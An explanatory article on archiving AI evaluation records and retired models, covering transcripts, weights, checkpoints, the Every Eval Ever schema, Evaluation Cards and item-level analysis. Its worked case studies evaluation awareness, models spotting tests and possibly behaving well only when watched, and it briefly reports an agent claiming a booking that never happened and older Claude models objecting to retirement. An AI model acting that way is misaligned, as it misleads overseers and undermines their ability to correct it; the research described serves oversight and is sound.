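# Shared archives of AI evaluation data and retained models across developers

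## What could be kept from an AI evaluation, and why

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives a model an input and applies a rule to score the output. Archiving an evaluation means keeping the record of the test, the tested model, or both, so that other people can later check the result or run a retroactive test, which is one devised after the model or its outputs were stored. Developers retire models quickly, meaning that they stop serving them, whether or not they keep the files. For example, Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, less than a year after its release, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*.

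### One evaluation run

Suppose a tester measures how well a model handles airline bookings, using a list of 100 customer requests. Each request is an item, which Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a "task". A program called the evaluation harness sends each item to the model and scores the answer. A model only produces text, so a second program, the scaffold, runs the flight searches and bookings specified in that text, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the model has finished. The transcript is the full record, with every message, tool call and tool result. An evaluation run is one pass through the 100 items with one model and one set of settings, and it produces a score, such as 71%.

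An archive that keeps only the final score of an evaluation, such as 71%, loses much of what the evaluation showed. Anthropic's guide describes a case from τ2-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and so "failed" a flight-booking item as written, although its solution served the customer better. Only the transcript shows why the item was scored as a failure. Transcripts can also be incomplete, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the airline's database. A careful archive would therefore keep the final state of the database as well.

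An archive could also keep the model itself. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which define its behaviour, according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*. Together with the right software, they make a runnable model. A checkpoint is a copy that the developer saves at one point during or after training. Developers who sell access usually offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions with their own identifiers. They sometimes also offer an alias, a name that they can point to a different snapshot at any time. If an evaluation run records only the alias, later readers may not know which model was tested. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for anyone to download, but not those of closed models.

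### What each kind of stored material allows

| What an archive keeps | In the booking example | Later tests it allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | The 71% | Recombining scores into new averages, rankings and trends | Whether the scoring was right |
| Item-level outputs | 100 prompts, final answers and scores | Regrading old answers; dropping faulty items | How the model reached an answer |
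| Full transcripts | Every message, tool call and tool result, with any written reasoning | Searching for conduct that nobody graded at the time | Anything the model did not write or do; any new situation |
| A runnable final model | The weights and the software to run them | Sending new prompts; inspecting internals; retraining | When in training a trait arose |
| Checkpoints from training | Weights saved at intervals | Running one test at every stage, to date a trait | Why the trait arose, unless the training data survives too |

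The entry for a runnable model assumes that the researcher has the weights. A researcher who has only the developer's API, the interface programs use to send the model prompts, can try new prompts but sees only what the developer chooses to return. For example, OpenAI removed token-level probabilities (how likely the model rates each possible next piece of text) from the interface for its GPT-3.5 models, according to *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024). Only people inside the developer examine a closed model's inner workings, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles found more than 250 publications whose methods required model weights.

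Retraining a model may also require more than the file used to run it. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech-recognition system whose finished model can be restored from one file containing its weights, configuration and tokenizer (the part that cuts text into units). Resuming the original training requires separate trainer checkpoints, which hold additional state.

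### A worked case: did the model know it was taking a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves well only when it spots a test, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose researchers want to check an old model for this ability.

Transcripts can help show whether a model suspected it was being tested, since models sometimes write the suspicion down, but average scores can't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, against 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anyone who holds the transcripts can repeat such a count years later, and may well get a different number. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, sampled 3,000 outputs from each of six open-weight models on prompts from an honesty test called MASK.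 They had another model, GPT-5.4, rate from 0 to 3 how much awareness of a test each output showed, with instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs scored zero. Because the team still had the outputs, it could then have them rescored from 0 to 100. This time, 57 to 67% of the outputs from the fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, scored above zero, most of them near the top. The team says the change of scale hardly affected its findings. That seems true of its main comparison, described below, but not of the rate at which models mention a test.

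Regrading a transcript cannot recover what the model did not write. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines unverbalized evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test without causing the model to produce words that acknowledge it. Researchers need the model itself to look for that state.

Researchers could send new prompts to a retained model to find out what it would have done under different conditions, which a stored transcript can't show. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* changed the scenarios given to open-weight models and found that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was. It disappeared, even in capable models, once the researchers removed instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt.

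Or they could look inside. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair opening "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At a given layer, a model represents a prompt $x$ as a long list of numbers, its activation $a(x)$. Averaging the differences gives a direction,

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right),$$

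and the score of any new prompt is the projection of its activation on $v$, scaled to length one. A low score means that the model represents the prompt as test-like. The team tried this on real user conversations and MASK items. At the best layer, every model reached an AUROC above 0.7, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test item looks more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation, and 0.5 is guessing.

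It is less clear how much this proves. User chats and benchmark items differ in style, and the direction may partly pick up style. The score also hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no better than for a random direction. But the models wrote about tests more often when the team pushed activations towards the test-like side in mid-answer, so the direction has some connection to whether they mention tests. This experiment needs the weights. *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* (Aranguri) describes a probability-based check that also needs them to run. It measures how likely a model is to say that it is in a test, whether or not it does, and ordinary transcripts do not contain those probabilities.

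Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, also let researchers see when a behaviour emerged. Olmo 3's developer released checkpoints from every stage of training, and *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports results from running the same 444 safety prompts on them, with eight attempts per prompt. At the end of pretraining, the long first stage on general text, about 1.2% of the written reasoning mentioned a test. The rate was far higher during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), dropped sharply after preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and rose again by about half over the final reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues, using different prompts and a different judge, saw no drop at the preference stage in the 32-billion-parameter model. Because the checkpoints are public, a third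 team can run its own tests to settle the disagreement.

The sweep also shows how missing material limits what can be explained. The public training data partly explained the rise during fine-tuning, since 21% of the example answers checked mentioned a test. There was no such explanation for the reinforcement learning stage, because nobody had released the answers that the model produced and learned from.

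The same checkpoints can also show when in training a behavior appeared. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) traces a weakness for fabricated statistics back to the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 and finds that it persists through every later stage. For closed models, this kind of tracing depends on the developer. In a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who worked with OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one reinforcement-learning run, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

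### The argument for retroactive tests

The vale.rocks essay *AI Model History is Being Lost* makes the general case for keeping closed models, which vanish when their developers stop hosting them. It argues that future models will differ from present ones in ways nobody can foresee, and that people will want to check older models for characteristics they discover in newer ones, which they can't do if the older models are gone. Its main example is the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, which the public can no longer use, so nobody outside OpenAI can run a new benchmark on it. The essay adds that withdrawing a model also reduces accountability, because outsiders can no longer check claims about its faults.

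Evaluation awareness fits this argument well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested much more often than earlier models did, and researchers are still developing methods to detect awareness that models don't write down. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) gives 30 November 2026 as the model's tentative retirement date. After that, outsiders will have only old transcripts to study, unless Anthropic makes an exception.

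Other researchers have already run into the problem. The team behind *Do language models practice what they preach?* found its GPT results difficult to reproduce once OpenAI had deprecated the interface to those models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a collection of English and Czech texts that its makers generated mostly with closed models, precisely because such models change or disappear, while open weights can wait in storage. They were too late for the original GPT-3 of 2020, which they call "probably lost forever". (OpenAI may still have the weights. The loss is to everyone else.)

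The most common use is comparing model generations. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay its author calls unfinished, reports that older Claude models object more strongly to their own retirement than newer ones do. Checking that claim requires the older models.

The first objection is that most old models will never interest anyone. The vale.rocks essay comes close to this view, doubting that demand is, or will be, high enough to pay for a third party to host retired models. The objection is probably right about most models considered individually.

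Nobody can tell in advance which models will matter. Keeping only the famous ones wouldn't be enough, because comparisons often need an unremarkable model. The 10 to 15% for Sonnet 4.5 is striking only beside the 1 to 3% for its unremarkable predecessors. The Olmo sweep began from Olmo 3.1, a minor update that had only about three more weeks of reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 but mentioned tests roughly twice as often. Few people would have chosen to preserve that pair beforehand.

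How much the reply justifies keeping depends on cost. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing one large model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. This is a rough figure from an advocate of preservation, but even at ten times the price, keeping every final model it releases would be a trivial expense for a large developer. The estimate excludes the far higher cost of keeping a model running for anyone who asks, and the doubt about demand still applies there. The reply also doesn't justify keeping every checkpoint of every training run, which would require many times more storage.

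### What exists now

Shared collections of results exist, and the Every Eval Ever project offers a common record format for them. Some researchers also publish full outputs. For example, the Olmo sweep came with all its generated texts and the instructions to its judge. Anyone with enough disk space can download and keep a copy of an open-weight model.

Developers of closed models keep the weights themselves. Anthropic normally keeps a retired model's weights internally, and has promised to do so for its publicly released models for at least the life of the company, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API.

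No archive appears to hold runnable closed models from several developers. The closest is the Gen AI Archive, a project of the University of St. Gallen and Internet Archive Switzerland, a foundation that Internet Archive (2026) announced in May 2026. The project is meant to preserve both the models and their results, according to heise online's *Humanity's Memory*. Swissinfo's *St. Galler Stiftung archiviert KI-Modelle* reports that the partners have begun with publicly accessible language models and aim to archive all public and future ones, so that researchers can later study questions such as what prejudices the models had. "Publicly accessible" could loosely cover a closed chatbot that anyone may use, but the foundation could store such a model only if the developer handed over the weights. None of these announcements mentions a developer that has done so.

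The remaining examples are proposals. *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024) called for ways of retiring commercial models that still allow research on old versions. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that in October 2026 a user campaigning to save GPT-4o asked OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights, but not the training data or methods.

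## A common record format for evaluation results

Testers have published scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% for LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same test. The test, MMLU, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The scores differ because the testers used different harnesses, not because either score is a mistake. HELM, from Stanford University, gave the higher score, and lm-eval-harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, gave the lower one. A reader who has only the two numbers can't tell which to compare with another model's score.

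### How the same test gives different numbers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran into this gap in 2023, when its public leaderboard showed much lower scores for LLaMA than Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares eight models under the two harnesses and the test makers' original code. The three programs used slightly different prompts. For example, lm-eval-harness left out the line that names the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the answers.

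The scoring differed more. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM had the model write an answer and gave a point only for the right letter, so a model got no point if its most likely output was some other word. lm-eval-harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including both letter and text.

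| Model | HELM | lm-eval-harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |

No fixed correction converts the scores in one column into those in another. LLaMA 65B scores 15 points lower under lm-eval-harness than under HELM, while GPT-NeoX scores almost 8 points higher. The ranking changes too, since Falcon 40B beats LLaMA 65B only under lm-eval-harness. To interpret a score, readers need the harness's version as well as its name, because volunteers changed the MMLU code in lm-eval-harness to match the original while Hugging Face was writing its post.

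Later models had the same problem. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Google's paper on its Gemini models gave an MMLU score of 71.8% with five worked examples in the prompt, while an outside team measured 65.22%. Many model papers leave out the prompts an outsider would need to find the cause of such a gap.

Two reports can also differ when the model did exactly the same thing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, and researchers use it to check how much a compressed copy of a model has lost. For each token (a piece of text, often part of a word), take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Call the sum over the whole text $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}$. Some programs average this sum over tokens and others over words:

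$$\text{PPL}_{\text{token}} = e^{\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}/N_{\text{tokens}}}, \qquad \text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = e^{\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}/N_{\text{words}}}.$$

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give both figures for the model Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. It scores 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, with the same $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}$ in both. Only the denominator differs, and it follows that

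$$\text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = \left(\text{PPL}_{\text{token}}\right)^{N_{\text{tokens}}/N_{\text{words}}}.$$

The two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word. For OPT-6.7B, the scores are 10.86 and 12.29, which imply about 1.05, so the same conversion does not work for both models. Someone who found 5.47 for the original Llama in one paper and 8.79 for a compressed copy in another might conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, when it could have done no damage.

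### What a record contains

Every Eval Ever is meant to keep the missing context with the score. It consists of a schema (a list of named fields with rules about what each may hold) and a public collection of records that follow it. The project launched in February 2026, according to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group that runs the project.

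Each record is a JSON file (plain text made of field names and values) about one evaluation run. Here is a shortened, invented record for the airline-booking test described earlier, in version 0.2.2 of the schema:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "airline_booking/examplelab/model-x-2026-03-01/1772668800.0",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1772668800.0",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
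    "source_organization_name": "Example University",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.87" },
  "model_info": {
    "id": "examplelab/model-x-2026-03-01",
    "inference_platform": "examplelab"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "airline_booking",
    "source_data": { "source_type": "other" },
    "generation_config": {
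      "generation_args": { "temperature": 0.0, "max_tokens": 4096 }
    },
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_id": "accuracy",
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "lower_is_better": false
    },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.71 }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": { "format": "jsonl" }
}
```

The source block records whether the tester ran the evaluation or somebody copied the number from a paper or leaderboard. A copied number would have the source type "documentation". The block also gives the tester's relationship to the model's developer, because a developer has an interest in a high score. The next field gives the harness and its version. In records of the two LLaMA results, readers could find the cause of the 15-point gap in this field.

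In the model block, the identifier should be the exact name that the developer's API uses. OpenAI and Anthropic usually include a date, as in "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", but Google's "gemini-2.5-pro" has none, so it may be only an alias. Another field records the remote service the tester used or, for a local run, the name and version of the software that ran the weights. The same weights can give different results with different services or software.

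The generation settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the maximum output length. For an agent, contributors can add its tools, its time and cost limits, and details of the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where it acts. Contributors leave out any unknown setting instead of entering a default.

Each result then includes a description of its metric. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test, where the score is the share of problems solved. The field "lower_is_better" records whether lower scores are better, and other fields give the range and the uncertainty. In one record from the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, the organisation Arcadia Impact tested the model grok-2-1212 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and got an accuracy of 0.038. The record marks this as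 a proportion between 0 and 1, so it means 3.8%, not 0.038%.

The last block points to an optional second file with one line per item. Each line contains the prompt, the reference answer, the output and the score, with optional fields for token counts, response times and errors. For conversations and agents, the line holds the sequence of messages with every tool call. Each item also has a fingerprint calculated from its prompt and reference answer, so an analyst can match the same question across two collections that number their questions differently. There is no top-level item field for the final state of the airline's database, so a tester would have to put it in the general-purpose metadata field or store it elsewhere.

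### Partial, permanent and duplicate records

Batzner and colleagues chose to accept partial records, since requiring a temperature and a prompt would have excluded most existing results. The collection therefore contains many scores that nobody can interpret fully.

Each run gets a randomly generated identifier (UUID), and the schema has no rule for deciding when two runs are the same. Both LLaMA results can therefore be valid records, each showing the harness used. If a third person submits an MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness, the checking software issues a warning, and the project accepts the record but marks the harness as missing.

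Analysts therefore have to remove duplicates themselves, which takes some work. The project's own list of its most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice, once with hyphens and once with spaces. Counting names in the collection will overestimate the number of models, and averaging scores may count one result several times.

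Maintainers never alter the results in an accepted record, because a change would invalidate analyses that already used them. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a pointer to its replacement. A withdrawn record stays in place with a retraction flag and a short reason. This suits an archive because later readers can reconstruct what an earlier analyst saw. But everyone who downloads the data has to follow the pointers and flags, and anyone who doesn't will include withdrawn scores. Batzner and colleagues describe the procedure as a proposal, since nobody had yet disputed a record.

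### Converting and checking submissions

Few people would retype old logs into a new format, so the project supplies converters for three harnesses. These are HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Each harness stores its results differently:

- Inspect AI writes a single log, which holds the settings, the steps of the run, the scores and a trace of each item.
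- HELM spreads this information over at least four files, and its converter has to combine them. If a fifth file with the summary statistics is missing, the converted record may have no average score.
- lm-eval-harness writes a results file for the averages. It saves the individual items only if the tester turned this on, and the person converting the results must then ask for them as well.

Conversion can add information. When an Inspect AI log gives the model only as "gpt-4o-mini", the converter may find the dated snapshot in the details of the individual outputs and record that instead. Conversion can also introduce errors, as when an item from lm-eval-harness has no numeric score. The converter then enters a zero and marks the answer as wrong, which conflicts with the project's rule against silent defaults. An analyst who relied on the converted file could mistake the missing grade for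 a failure by the model, and could find the mistake only by checking the original log.

Volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards, including AlpacaEval, RewardBench and SWE-bench, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. These converters usually import average scores and whatever context the leaderboard published.

Before a record enters the collection, software checks that it has the required fields, that each value has the right type and that any files it mentions exist. The software also warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission. Organisations that submit through their own Hugging Face accounts can have their results marked as verified, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*. None of these checks reruns the test, so a well-formed record with a wrong score would pass.

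Maintainers handle small changes to the schema themselves. For larger ones, somebody publishes a proposal, the community discusses it, and the maintainers decide by consensus or, failing that, by majority, with dissenting views recorded. They don't rule on which of two valid runs is correct. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had tested its agent with an outdated harness, the maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new run.

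### Size and gaps

On 4 May 2026 the collection, which Hugging Face hosts, held more than 200,000 average results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. Some models appear under more than one name, so the number of distinct models is certainly lower. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs would cost between $220,000 and $370,000 at the prices of mid-range and expensive models. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark, so their estimate is far too low for agent tests. Sharing results can avoid this cost, but only if the results come with enough context to replace a new run.

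Most records omit the settings used to run the model. Averaged over the 31 formats, contributors recorded the temperature in 23% of rows, the maximum output length in 23% and the inference platform (the service that ran the model) in 27%. These averages give a small format as much weight as a large one. Counting every row equally, the platform is missing or unknown in more than 98%. Much of the difference probably comes from one source, the paper-reading website alphaXiv, which accounts for 71% of the runs, since results taken from papers rarely include the settings.

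Even with these gaps, the collection can already show which benchmarks people have run on a given model and which nobody has tried. It is much weaker evidence for small differences between models, because an analyst usually can't rule out that the settings caused them. The records with item-level files are the valuable ones for retroactive tests. Batzner and colleagues used some of them to trace failed reproductions and to estimate the difficulty of individual questions.

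### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people read these records. It combines the run data from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and shows which information is present and which is missing. To decide what a good report should contain, the team extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, selected from 748 candidates. It also interviewed evaluators and policy staff (10 according to the paper's summary, 12 according to its list of participants). The team found the interviewees through its own contacts, and most were in North America.

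The tool calculates four signals:

| Signal | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether temperature and maximum output length are present; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits | Two settings are far from enough to repeat a run |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about a benchmark and its results have an entry | A full form can describe a poor test |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Depends on how submitters describe their relationship to the developer |
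| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ | Ignores chance variation between runs |

The tool also replaces a loose label such as "MATH" with a full path. The paper's example is a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The path shows that the score is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

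In June 2026 the tool covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one of the few reproducibility fields was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same pair, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' reports contained an average of 16.6% of those settings.

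When several organisations reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in matching names. The team checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand, and its software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. In one listed conflict, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on the test MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model. A clearer case is GPT-5 on the 500-question MATH test, where three organisations reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9%.

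The cards leave unknown values blank. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* states that an absent field represents a claim the developer did not make, and it rules out estimates. This rule is also sound for an archive, and the converter that turns missing scores into zeros breaks it.

### Fields that nobody has thought of yet

One reason to adopt a single standard is that it requires fewer converters. Translating each of 31 formats directly into every other would take 31 × 30 = 930 converters. With a common format, programmers need only 62, one into it and one out of it for each of the 31. A common format also lets an analyst write one program and run it on everyone's results.

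People who fix the fields today can't know what a future test will need, and the project's selection rule makes this problem worse. A field normally entered the schema only if an existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. The rule is a sensible way to get people to fill in a form, but it leaves out anything that nobody has yet thought to measure, which is what retroactive tests are about.

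The format already shows signs of strain. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* lists 79 open comments on version 0.2.2 of the schema and none resolved. One contributor asks how to record a system that passes work between several models, since a record assumes one. Another points out that no field separates a score on a single benchmark from an average over many, so their software has to guess. The requirements for Evaluation Cards have also grown. The June paper looked for two settings in an ordinary run, while the EvalEval Coalition now asks developers for seven. These include the reasoning budget (how much text a model may produce to work out its answer), which would not have applied to LLaMA 65B.

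New versions of the schema partly address the objection. They can add fields without changing old records, which remain valid under the version in force when they entered the collection. The new fields help only with future runs, because they stay empty in the old records.

Free-form slots called "additional_details" are more flexible, because contributors can put anything there immediately. Drupal, a website-software project, proposes to use the schema for its own AI tests and keep its special fields in these slots. But if two projects store the same information under different names, an analyst has to notice and reconcile the names, which is the problem the common format was supposed to solve.

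Keeping the raw logs is the better protection. In one study described earlier, models stopped showing evaluation awareness after the researchers removed certain instructions from the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Anyone studying evaluation awareness in old results would therefore want to see the system prompt. But when the Inspect AI converter processes a test with a single question and answer, it builds the item's input from the user's messages alone. The system prompt may survive in the settings for the whole run, but otherwise it is only in the original log. With that log, somebody can add a field to the schema, fix the converter and run it again.

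HELM's published records for one model contained blank answers. Only the lower-level files showed that the model had produced text and the software had then cut it off.

Keeping raw logs also makes the choice of standard less risky. OpenEval organises its data around individual items and their responses, while Every Eval Ever organises its data around runs. An archive that holds the logs can produce either format, or one that doesn't exist yet. The common record then serves as a catalogue for finding the right logs and making a first comparison. Every Eval Ever only partly supports this, because the file reference in a record points to the converted items, not the original log. An archive would also need to store the original log and link the record to it. To keep the log readable, the archive would need either software that can still open it or a copy in plain JSON, which Inspect AI can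 write.

Converting a log again can recover only what the harness saved, and lm-eval-harness may have saved no items. For a score copied from a paper, the archive has no log to convert unless the original tester kept one and is willing to share it.

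## Asking new questions of stored responses and transcripts

Researchers can use stored outputs from old tests for new purposes without running a model again. For example, AIMS's *EVOUNA*, a dataset listed by a Stanford lab, contains answers from five question-answering systems, and a person marked each answer right or wrong. One of the systems is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since retired. Anyone building an automatic grader can still try it on that model's answers and compare its marks with the human ones.

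Short answers like these are well suited to statistical analysis across thousands of items. An agent's transcript of a single task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the important part may be one line, so researchers usually need software to find it.

### Finding faulty questions

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, borrow two measures from educational testing. Let $x_{mi}$ be the score of model $m$ on item $i$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $M$ be the number of models. Then

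$$p_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_{mi}, \qquad r_i = \text{corr}_m\left(x_{mi},\ \sum_{k\neq i} x_{mk}\right).$$

The difficulty index $p_i$ is the share of models that got the item right, so a high value means an easy item. The discrimination $r_i$ is the correlation, across models, between the score on this item and the total score on all other items. On a good item, models that do well on the other items also do well, so $r_i$ is clearly positive. One MMLU item had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had values near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these. A wrong answer key can cause this, because models that answer correctly then lose the point.

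The team applied the measures to 567 items from MMLU, using 66 models from before November 2023, and to 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, using 72 models from after June 2024. MMLU-Pro is an expert-reviewed revision of MMLU with more answer options.

| Share of models that answered correctly | MMLU items | Their mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Their mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
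| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro items on which every model got the same score, since discrimination is undefined there.

On 144 of the 567 MMLU items, about a quarter, fewer than 20% of the models were right. Guessing among four options would give 25%. On average, stronger models did no better on these items than weaker ones. Some of the items may have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording, and others may have a tempting wrong option that fooled nearly every model of that period. Nobody can tell these apart from the statistics alone, so somebody has to read the 144 items, which is still much less work than reading all 567.

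The problem with MMLU-Pro is instead that much of it has become easy for current models. Of its 1,000 items, 373 were each answered correctly by at least 80% of the models. Its items do separate strong from weak models better than MMLU's at every level of difficulty, but the difference is not statistically significant in the 40% to 60% band, and the comparison in the top band includes only two MMLU items. Different groups of models took the two tests, so some of the advantage may come from the models rather than the items.

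These measures depend on which models are in the archive. To see how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues enlarged the MMLU-Pro group to 122 models and drew 1,000 random samples of 72 from it. On average, the new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. Leaving out each developer's models in turn changed little. The models are still not independent of each other, since many share training data or descend from one another and can make the same mistakes.

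Stored answers can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests, is meant to measure deduction. A typical item gives the facts that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, followed by the question of what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues looked for groups of items that the same models tended to get right, and found three. All 240 items in one group had the answer "sheep", 326 of the 329 in another had the answer "wolf", and almost all in the third had the answer "mouse" or "cat".

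If only deduction mattered, the animal in the answer should make no difference. The team suggests that models differ partly in which animals they tend to name. A model that tends to answer "wolf", because people often fear wolves, would get the wolf items right without deducing anything. The finding does not show how much of any model's score came from this habit, but nobody could have noticed the habit from average scores.

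### The case for publishing every response

Jiang and colleagues conclude that testers should publish item-level data with every benchmark result, wherever law and ethics allow, including the items, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores. Every evaluation run already produces this material, but testers usually discard it after calculating the average. Policymakers and buyers then rely on a number they cannot check.

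One objection to publishing existing responses is the extra work. The team replies that nobody has to run a model again, so the work is mostly converting, checking and uploading the data. This seems right for one tester with one set of results, but the team concedes that pooling everyone's data is a larger job that needs steady funding and people to maintain the storage, correct errors and help contributors.

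Its own collection, OpenEval, is meant to show that the job can be done. The current paper reports more than 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 items, from 444 models. An earlier abstract by Jiang and colleagues gives 10 million responses and 155,000 items, and an older OpenEval website gives more than 8 million responses and 225,000 items. The item count has fallen since that website, even though the number of responses has grown, probably because the team changed how it counts items or removed some. The collection is still growing. Open Eval Commons, the non-profit that publishes the dataset, lists it at 10.9 million rows, and a recent contribution added 51,850 responses from 25 models to a test called DocHop. A row may not be exactly one response, so 10.7 million is the safer figure.

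The paper's figures work out to about 67 responses per item, so most of the 444 models have never answered most of the items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

An example record on OpenEval's website contains Gemini 3 Pro's answer to a user's request from WildBench, a test that uses real conversations. GPT-4o graded the answer 0.78 against a checklist. The record also includes the conversation, the generation settings, the name of the judge and the checklist. A later researcher who distrusts GPT-4o as a judge can give the same answer and checklist to a better one. Repeating the original grading requires GPT-4o itself, so an archive may need to preserve judges as well as the models they graded.

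### Finding out why a rerun gives different scores

Stored responses are also useful when a model is still available but rerunning it gives a different result. Batzner and colleagues reran three open-weight models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's published records item by item. They matched items by the fingerprint in each record, which worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. All three failures were on Entity-Matching, which uses pairs of product listings.

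HELM selects 1,000 pairs for that benchmark at random, with a fixed seed that should give the same selection every time. But a newer version of pandas, the software library HELM uses to build the table of pairs, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. HELM numbers the items by position, so all 1,000 item numbers matched although none of the prompts did. An analyst who joined the two files by number would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

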